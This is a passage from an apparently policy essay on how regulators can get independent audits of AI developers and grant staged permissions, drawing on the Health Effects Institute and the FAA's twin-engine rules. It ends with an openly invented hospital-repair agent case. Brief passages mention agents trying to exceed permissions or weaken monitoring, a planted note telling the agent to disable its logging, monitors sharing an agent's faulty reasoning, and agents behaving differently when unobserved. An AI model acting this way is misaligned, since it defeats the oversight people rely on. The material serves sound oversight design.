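Another approach is to have both sides of a dispute pay for the research. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study the harm exhaust fumes do. The agency and the world's vehicle makers typically contribute about equally, according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*. The sponsors don't run the studies. One committee of outside scientists chooses the research, another reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whichever side they help.

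Its best-known job was to recheck a study that industry distrusted. Harvard's Six Cities Study (1993) followed about 8,000 American adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, it found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. When the EPA relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society to propose limits on fine particles, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality.

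Harvard eventually agreed to let analysts chosen by the institute see the data. The institute picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, who had not worked on either study. The team checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the calculations, and tried other reasonable methods. In 2000 it put the difference in death rates at 28 percent, almost the same as Harvard's figure. It also reported two findings that a reviewer trying to please the EPA might have left out. The risk was concentrated among people with less schooling, and in the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also linked to deaths, and allowing for it weakened the link with particles.

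Here the firms were challenging evidence that the regulator liked, whereas most cases so far have been the reverse. The arrangement works in both situations, but the recheck took about three years, which would be far too long for an AI model.

The Health Effects Institute is still running. Its annual report, *Expanding Our Vision for a Healthier Environment* (2025), describes work under a research plan that lasts until 2030, and HigherGov lists a federal grant for the EPA's contribution to that plan. But joint funding protects the research only while the sponsors want different answers, and that protection would end if an administration came to share the carmakers' view of pollution rules. Either sponsor can also threaten to withdraw its funding.

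### Who decides what an AI evaluator may publish

AI developers have promised their evaluators independence while negotiating its terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. To keep trade secrets from reaching rivals, the companies were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from also working at another.

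*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work. It said evaluators it already knew decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

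Anthropic's exception for newcomers makes some sense, since a new evaluator is more likely to publish a secret by accident. But a new evaluator also has the most reason to please the company, because it has no reputation yet and hopes to be asked back. Letting the company check reports only for secrets would guard against accidental disclosure without giving it a veto over the conclusions.

Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk. A training method that rewards a model for hiding its reasoning, for example, could be both crucial intellectual property and something the reader needs to know.

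OpenAI, for example, had a contractual right to redact the METR and Redwood Research report on the Hugging Face break-in before publication. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from cuts they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Comments from the subject of a report often correct mistakes. But changes of emphasis are harder to detect than a blacked-out paragraph, and most people read only the summary.

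A regulator could ask for the draft that the company received along with the published version. It could also insist that the contract spell out the narrow redaction right that Charnock and colleagues propose:

- The company may remove only kinds of information listed in advance, such as security details and unreleased training methods.
- It has a fixed number of days to do so, after which the evaluator may publish.
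- The regulator gets the full text, under a duty of secrecy.
- Somebody other than the company settles disputes about what counts as a secret.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, made similar demands in an open letter in September. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the letter also called for access to the company's board and protection from retaliation. The letter's signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The coalition's members would get much of the work, so they have an interest too, but none of these demands would make the work easier or better paid.

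### Is METR too close to the companies?

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the established evaluators have too many ties to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Critics also complain about the evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

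METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, though it has disclosed that Anthropic lets it use models for free. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That helps, but a regulator would also want to know when the talks about the appointment began.

An evaluator with friends and former colleagues at a company might be lenient, while one that fears catastrophe might be harsh. METR's record doesn't fit either criticism very well, because it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but rejected much of the argument for it. However, that record is small, and a shared outlook can do harm that isn't visible in a verdict. If METR and Anthropic's safety staff learned the field from the same people, they may overlook the same dangers, just as two weedkiller studies that put their hives in the same place would share a flaw.

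Banning reviewers with ties to developers would exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit.

A regulator can instead make evaluators wait a year or so before joining a developer, because the prospect of a job there soon gives them a reason to be lenient. A regulator can also bring in a second reviewer from outside the circle, such as a security firm or an aviation safety specialist. The Forum recommended this in its letter, which called for evaluators with different perspectives at each company.

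### Audit duties and a December deadline

Governments have started to require or encourage outside review, but have mostly left the choice of reviewer to the developer. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but the company first decides who is suitable. Illinois's SB 315 also includes audit requirements. With any such law, a regulator needs to know who picks the auditor, who can dismiss it and who sees the full report.

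The White House has relied on voluntary pledges. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will write their own minimum internal standards for their safety controls. They have until 31 January to put these in place, so an auditor could start work before there are standards to audit against.

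At least one developer admits that paying its reviewers is a problem. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty, and acknowledged in the announcement that such work shouldn't be arranged this way.

### Who should hire the auditor instead

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed a market of private regulators. The government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license the regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government could revoke the licence of any regulator that was too lenient. The regulators would compete to find better methods and could change them faster than a legislature can.

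Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets the state approve up to five such verifiers in a pilot, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed ones. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. He compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that approved bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence for the comparison. Strobl and Xia (2011) studied companies rated both by an agency that the companies paid and by one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

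Weil also argues that a government able to spot a lenient verifier would hardly need verifiers, which seems too strong. Gujarat's board didn't have to repeat every audit, because random checks on a fifth of the readings, together with the other reforms, were enough to change behaviour. AI has no equivalent of a dust reading that a second engineer can repeat a fortnight later, but a regulator could plant faults instead, for example by asking a developer to leave a known gap in a copy of its monitoring system and seeing whether the auditor finds it.

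Weil would rather make developers carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to assess the danger carefully and to keep assessing it while the policy runs. This is why American car insurers fund crash research, including the study of Waymo's taxis.

The incentive fails for the worst disasters, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the policy pays out at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million of it. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of extreme risks, make insurers disclose their assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. An insurer also pays only for harm that a victim can prove the developer caused, which may be difficult with AI.

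Pooled funding is closer to what Gujarat did. Developers would pay a levy, and a public body would use it to hire and assign evaluators. Developers could then no longer choose or pay their own reviewers, and no one would have to wait for claims to come in to learn that a reviewer was careless. Random assignment would be weaker than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. Conflicts of interest could rule out most of those in any one case. A regulator could still pay evaluators centrally and check their work.

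### When the government leans on its own tester

A public laboratory doesn't need a developer's business, but it does need its government's support. CAISI, the American testing centre, also needs companies' consent, and it has had trouble with both. Officials have renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials later told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they implemented a presidential order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

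In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November ABC News reported that critics feared the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

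Fears about altered findings aren't evidence that anyone has altered one. But because the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders can't check, so they should give less weight to any reassurance that officials pass on from it. Private auditors could face the same problem, because a House bill described in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) would have the Commerce Department accredit them.

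A legal duty to publish on a fixed schedule would make this kind of pressure harder to hide. A second tester under another government would also help, provided the first government can't delay its access. The White House reportedly delayed access for Britain's institute in September.

### Which safeguard blocks which route

| Route | Safeguard that blocks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
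| The developer picks the reviewer | A public body assigns one, at random where possible | Too few qualified reviewers to choose from |
| The developer pays | A levy and a central pool at a fixed fee | The reviewer takes the fee and does little work |
| Hope of repeat work | Assignment by others, plus random back-checks and pay for accuracy | Reviewers hope for a job at the developer instead |
| Control of publication | A narrow redaction right, with the full text going to the regulator | Comments from the company change the emphasis |
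| Shared staff and outlook | Disclosure of ties, waiting periods, a second reviewer from another field | The second reviewer knows less about AI |
| Dependence on the firm's expertise | Public funding for skilled staff and computing power; direct access to data | Developers can pay the same people more |
| Political pressure on a public tester | A legal duty to publish; a second tester elsewhere | Governments cut the budget |

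Most of these safeguards need legislation or money, but disclosure doesn't. Before the auditors start work in the new year, officials could ask each of the six companies to publish its auditor's contract, including the fee, the redaction terms and the conditions for ending it early. If a company refused, the regulator would have reason to give its audit less weight.

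## Grant credit in stages and set the terms for withdrawing it

A regulator that finds a developer's evidence fairly convincing can allow part of what the developer asked for, limited to uses where a mistake would do little damage. It can also state what track record would justify wider permission and what would end the permission. This limits the harm if the developer is wrong and produces evidence from ordinary use, which no test can fully replace.

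Airliners with two engines won the right to cross oceans in this way between 1977 and 1995.

### The 60-minute rule

*Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis 2013) traces the old restriction on twin-engine planes to the unreliability of piston engines. In 1952 a piston engine failed about once every 4,000 hours. A twin would therefore lose both engines for unrelated reasons about once in 8 million flight hours, and a fleet of 200 twins flying 2,500 hours a year each could expect one such double failure every 16 years. More powerful piston engines also failed more often, so four small engines were safer than two large ones. In 1953 American regulators barred planes with fewer than four engines from flying more than 60 minutes from an airport, measured at their speed with one engine out.

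Jet engines failed much less often, and more powerful ones were no less reliable. The FAA exempted three-engined jets in 1964 but kept the rule for twins. Keeping it became expensive once Boeing developed the 767, a twin that could cross the Atlantic. A 767 could fly 190 people from St. Louis to Paris for about $30,000, compared with $56,000 for a 747 with 370 seats, so it suited routes that would never fill a 747.

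Boeing asked the FAA to relax the rule in 1980. Lynn Helms, who led the agency in the early 1980s, told Boeing's Dick Taylor that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine planes fly long routes over water. That answer gave Boeing nothing to test. By late 1983, Helms had a specific objection, mainly about what would happen after an engine failed. A plane with one engine out has to fly lower, where ice forms, and he doubted that the remaining engine could power the electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems while keeping the plane in the air. Boeing offered extra sources of electrical power and better fire suppression in the cargo hold. Helms had reportedly changed his mind by the time he left office in January 1984.

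Taylor also argued that engines had become so reliable that two were extremely unlikely to fail on one flight for unrelated reasons. But in July 1983 an Air Canada 767 had run out of fuel after the ground crew made a unit conversion error, and the captain had glided it to a former air base. A month later a United crew had to shut down both engines of a 767 when they overheated, though they restarted them. Taylor replied that running out of fuel stops four engines as surely as two. He was right, but neither crew had lost its engines to unrelated failures, the kind his figures described.

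### From 75 minutes to 180

The FAA widened its permission in steps:

| Minutes from an airport | Year | Most shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | What had to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, in the Caribbean | 1977 | No limit set | A review of the route, which had mild weather and many airports |
| 120 | 1985 | 0.05 | 250,000 engine hours for that aircraft and engine; a year's flying by the airline |
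| 180 | 1988 | 0.02 | A year at 120 minutes |
| More than 180 | 2007 | 0.01 | Fire suppression and other systems that last the whole diversion |

A twin logs two engine hours for every hour it flies, and a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours means one shutdown every 50,000 engine hours. DeSantis lists the 0.05 limit among the 1985 terms. However, according to FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the agency had no defined reliability standard until the end of 1988. Before then, it required a fix for every cause of engine trouble it found.

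The shutdown rate was a good measure because nobody could have waited for enough planes to lose both engines. A single shutdown is rarely a disaster, since the other engine can carry the plane, but shutdowns happen often enough to count. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, about five would occur in 250,000 engine hours.

The FAA approved particular combinations of aircraft and engine, and each airline then had to qualify separately, because bad maintenance can ruin a good engine. An FAA official admitted to being "a little surprised" by the number of engine problems in the first six months of flights. In three cases, the crew had to shut down an engine because poor maintenance had left it short of oil, which showed why it was sensible to qualify each airline separately.

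When the manufacturers pressed for 180 minutes in 1987, the FAA's Jerald Davis said he wanted a longer record from more airlines. The 120-minute terms also had faults. In a study the FAA commissioned, *A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft*, Simpson and Ausrotas (1987) pointed out that the agency measured the 120 minutes in still air. A strong headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20 percent or more, but the fire suppression in the hold was designed to last little more than 120 minutes. The FAA also didn't require airlines to practise a diversion on one engine, so a crew might fly its first with passengers on board. The agency initially refused to give the pilots' union the study and took a year to release it.

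### The chance of losing both engines

At the 0.02 rate, each engine has a 0.00002 chance of shutting down in any given hour. Take an eight-hour flight on which a shutdown leads to a three-hour diversion:

chance that one engine shuts down = 2 × 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00032

chance that the other fails during the diversion = 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006

chance of both = 0.00032 × 0.00006 ≈ 2 in 100 million

Defense Daily published the same figure but wrongly described it as a risk per hour of engine operation. At 1,000 such flights a day, roughly the number worldwide in the early 2000s, the event would happen about once in 140 years. Most diversions are shorter than three hours, so the true risk from independent failures should be lower.

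The shutdown rate appears twice in the calculation, so halving it cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA relied on this when it proposed opening routes beyond 180 minutes. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a twin could fly four times as far from an airport, on average, with no more risk than before. A 1952 piston engine failed 12.5 times as often as an engine at the 0.02 limit, so two independent failures were about 156 times as likely over a diversion of the same length.

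All this assumes that the failures are unrelated. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. That adds 0.00032 × 0.001, or 32 in 100 million, so the total risk is about 18 times as high and both engines fail somewhere in the world about every eight years. (Defense Daily makes the same assumption but puts the increase at 1,668 times, which would require one shutdown in ten to share a cause.) Better engines also help less, because almost all of the risk now comes from shared causes, so halving the shutdown rate only halves the risk.

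Shared causes of engine failure are common enough to worry about. In its 2003 proposal, the FAA called them, along with running out of fuel, the biggest threat on long flights. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines after mechanics installed the same kind of part incorrectly in each, and volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a 747. FAA (2007) recorded ten cases since 1982 in which a maintenance error caused more than one engine to fail.

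The maintenance rules for long flights are therefore meant to prevent people from making the same mistake on both engines. An airline shouldn't schedule the same routine job, such as changing an oil filter, on both engines during one visit. If it can't avoid working on both, it needs a procedure to prevent a shared error. FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* explains that using two or more mechanics reduces the risk. Airlines also track how much oil each engine uses and do a special check before departure. New designs must warn the crew of low fuel while there is still enough to reach an airport.

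### When the FAA takes permission away

The FAA tracks the worldwide shutdown rate of each aircraft and engine combination. If the rate rises above the limit, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the approval. Each airline also tracks its own average over the past 12 months. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the current rule, an airline must review its whole operation if that average passes 0.05 for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, or 0.03 for the next stage.

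Exceeding one of these limits starts an investigation but doesn't automatically end the permission, because a small airline can exceed a limit through bad luck. Ten planes flying ten hours a day build up 73,000 engine hours a year. A single shutdown gives that airline a rate of 0.014, above the 0.01 limit, and stays in the average for a year. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's permission solely for a high rate. If it finds that the airline's own practices caused a series of shutdowns, it can shorten the permitted distance or revoke the permission until the airline has fixed them. It may also demand changes after one alarming event, even if the rate is within the limit.

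Defense Daily noted that pilots can keep an engine out of the shutdown statistics by throttling it back to idle instead. This is often sensible, since an idling engine still supplies power. But a regulator that counted only shutdowns would miss some engine problems, so it should also count engines left at idle.

### The 777 skips the queue

In 1990 Boeing began selling the 777, a large twin-engined airliner, and asked for permission to fly it up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport as soon as it entered service. Otherwise airlines would have had to wait about two years to use its full range. Airbus opposed the idea. It was selling the A340, which had four engines and so wasn't subject to the limit.

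The FAA had considered two similar requests from engine makers, and both had failed because the engines fell short of expectations. This time it set conditions in place of the missing record. Boeing had to show that the design avoided the causes of past shutdowns, run the engine through 3,000 simulated flights and the aircraft through 1,000, and fix any problem that affected long flights. Test crews flew eight three-hour diversions on one engine, as much diversion time as the 767 had built up in its first five years of long flights. FAA officials spent 120,000 hours on the work, about three times as many as on any other plane.

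The Airbus A320's record also encouraged the FAA. Four months after the plane entered service, its engines had a shutdown rate of 0.14, seven times the limit for 180 minutes. But only two shutdowns occurred in the first two years, and the rate fell below 0.02 once the first dropped out of the 12-month average. The FAA concluded that the engines had been reliable all along.

In May 1995 the FAA approved the 777 for 180 minutes. Europe's authorities allowed only 120 at first. They wanted 20,000 hours of service from two of the engine types and 50,000 from the third, a completely new design. If those were engine hours, 20,000 would be too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours from a rate of 0.05, since one would expect 0.4 shutdowns at the first rate and one at the second. But the Europeans could have detected a really bad engine, since a rate of 0.14 would produce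 about three shutdowns. That seems to justify a fairly short wait. United, the first airline to fly the 777, also kept to 120 minutes for a few months to reassure its pilots.

In 2003 a United 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. In 2013 DeSantis judged that no plane had been lost to a danger that the long-flight rules address. We can't tell from this good record whether the Americans or the Europeans were right in 1995, because either policy would very probably have led to it.

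### What AI regulators can copy

An AI regulator could likewise grant permission in stages and for a specific combination of model, tools and safeguards. A permission should name all three because the same model can be safe with one set of tools and dangerous with another.

The shutdown rate is harder to copy because AI has no agreed equivalent. A plausible candidate is how often an agent tries to exceed its permissions and safeguards block it. But a regulator couldn't simply multiply the rate of attempts by the chance that a safeguard misses one, since the same faulty justification may lead the agent to make an attempt and the model monitoring it to allow it.

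A new model also has no record of its own. The 767 with Pratt & Whitney engines took about two years to pass 250,000 engine hours, and the engines at the end were much like those at the start. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of the mostly software tasks that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, that length grows tenfold in the year that the FAA required at each stage. But an agent can complete thousands of tasks in a week, so it can build a record far faster than an airliner.

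Credit for an AI system therefore needs an expiry date, even if the developer doesn't change the model, because attackers get better tools for tricking it and users start giving it harder tasks.

### An invented case: computer repairs in hospitals

This case and its numbers are made up. Thirty hospitals use an AI agent to repair faults on their office computers, which handle email and appointments. Each hospital needs about 100 repairs a week, and a technician must approve every action the agent takes. The developer says the agent is safe without these approvals. In 20,000 test repairs on a copy of a hospital's network, the agent made no serious error, meaning one that loses records, exposes patients' data or stops bookings for more than an hour.

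The regulator begins by writing down what it believes:

| Entry | Repairs by an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Assumption | There is only a 20 percent chance that the agent is safe without approvals |
| Meaning of "safe" | One serious error in 50,000 repairs; an unsafe agent makes one in 5,000 |
| Origin | Incidents in which other agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring |
| Developer's claim | The agent is safe, and approvals only waste time |
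| Decision that turns on it | Whether technicians must go on approving each action |
| Would change the regulator's mind | A clean record that survives outside checks, followed by a clean record in real hospitals |
| Would change the developer's mind | A serious error that the agent made while following its instructions |

It then works out how sure it needs to be. Waiting for approval costs hospital staff 20 minutes per repair. A serious error costs 5,000 hours of lost work, which comes to 6 minutes per repair for a safe agent and 60 for an unsafe one. If *p* is the probability that the agent is safe, dropping approvals saves time when

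6*p* + 60(1 − *p*) < 20

or when *p* is above 74 percent. That figure is for a permission covering ten hospitals. If all thirty dropped approvals, the same mistake could hit several at once, when they couldn't lend each other technicians. The regulator doubles the cost of an error to allow for this, and the threshold rises to 93 percent.

A safe agent would complete 20,000 repairs without a serious error 67 percent of the time, and an unsafe one less than 2 percent of the time. Taken at face value, the test raises the probability that the agent is safe from 20 to 90 percent. But the regulator sees a 20 percent chance that a flaw in the test guaranteed a clean result, and allowing for that lowers the probability to 46 percent.

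The regulator spends four weeks on checks. An inspector compares the results with the original logs and confirms that the developer ran no other trials. An outside analyst recounts the errors and confirms that the 20,000 faults differed from one another. Evaluators chosen by the regulator plant traps, such as a note on a computer telling the agent to switch off its logging, and the agent ignores them. They also confirm from inside the company that the version tested is the one on sale. A reviewer hired to attack the developer's case objects that the agent may behave differently once nobody approves its actions. None of the tests can settle this, so the regulator has to use the first stage to find out.

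After the checks, the regulator estimates a 2 percent chance of a flaw and an 82 percent chance of safety. That is enough for ten hospitals but not for thirty.

| What the regulator has | Probability that the agent is safe | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Its starting assumption | 20% | Approve every action |
| The developer's test, with a 20% chance of a flaw | 46% | Approve every action |
| The same test after the checks | 82% | Drop approvals at ten hospitals |
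| 10,000 repairs at those hospitals, no serious error | 96% | Drop approvals at all thirty |
| 10,000 repairs at those hospitals, one serious error | 73% | Restore approvals |

The first permission has these terms:

- The agent may make only changes that a technician can undo within an hour, and it may not touch medical equipment.
- It may not work on a system and its backup on the same day, for the same reason that airlines don't service both engines at once. A different company's model checks each repair.
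- After 10,000 repairs without a serious error, which should take ten weeks, the permission extends to all thirty hospitals.
- One serious error brings back approvals at all the hospitals until the regulator knows the cause.
- More than eight blocked attempts to exceed its permissions in four weeks lead to a review. In the tests the agent made one attempt per 1,000 repairs, so the regulator expects about four. If that rate holds, chance alone will cause a review about one time in fifty.
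- The developer reports how many repairs the agent hands back to technicians. An agent that gives up on every hard job will look safe, much as an idling engine does.
- The permission ends after six months, or as soon as the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards.

Requiring technicians' approval again is much less disruptive than grounding an airliner, so the regulator can do it after a single error. But hospitals must keep enough technicians to give that approval. If hospitals lay them off, the regulator will be reluctant to withdraw the permission even when it should.

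### If a check fails

Suppose the analyst finds that the developer made its 20,000 test faults by copying 2,000 originals ten times each, with trivial changes. If the copies add no evidence, an unsafe agent would pass the test 67 percent of the time and a safe one 96 percent. The probability that the agent is safe then rises only from 20 to 26 percent, even though the developer's statement about 20,000 repairs was literally true.

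The regulator keeps requiring technicians' approval but doesn't have to turn the developer away. The thirty hospitals already do 3,000 repairs a week with approval, and the regulator can count how often a technician blocks an action that would have caused a serious error. Six weeks without such a block would raise the probability that the agent is safe to about 90 percent, enough to start dropping approvals at ten hospitals. If the agent is safe, those six weeks waste about 1,400 hours of staff time at the ten hospitals. The regulator may also wonder what else the developer's summary left out, and raise its estimate of the probability that the agent has a flaw.

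### The cost of waiting

Even when every check succeeds, the other twenty hospitals must keep approving repairs for the ten weeks of the first stage. If the agent is safe, waiting wastes about 2,700 hours of their staff's time. If it is unsafe, waiting saves them about 33,000 hours. With an 82 percent chance that the agent is safe, waiting saves about 3,900 hours on average.

That result depends heavily on the 20-minute delay. If approval delayed each repair by 40 minutes, the threshold for all thirty hospitals would fall to 74 percent, and the regulator should stop requiring approval at all of them as soon as the checks were done. The regulator should measure the delay rather than guess it, since measuring it is easy and would take only a few days, compared with a month for checking the developer's figures.

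Three months into the permission, the developer will probably want to replace the model with a better one. The old model's record is some evidence about the developer's methods, but it can't prove the new model safe. The regulator might start the new one at 40 percent instead of 20. If it passed the same test and checks, the probability would come to 92 percent. The new model could start at ten hospitals straight away, but it would need more evidence from use to reach the 93 percent required for all thirty.
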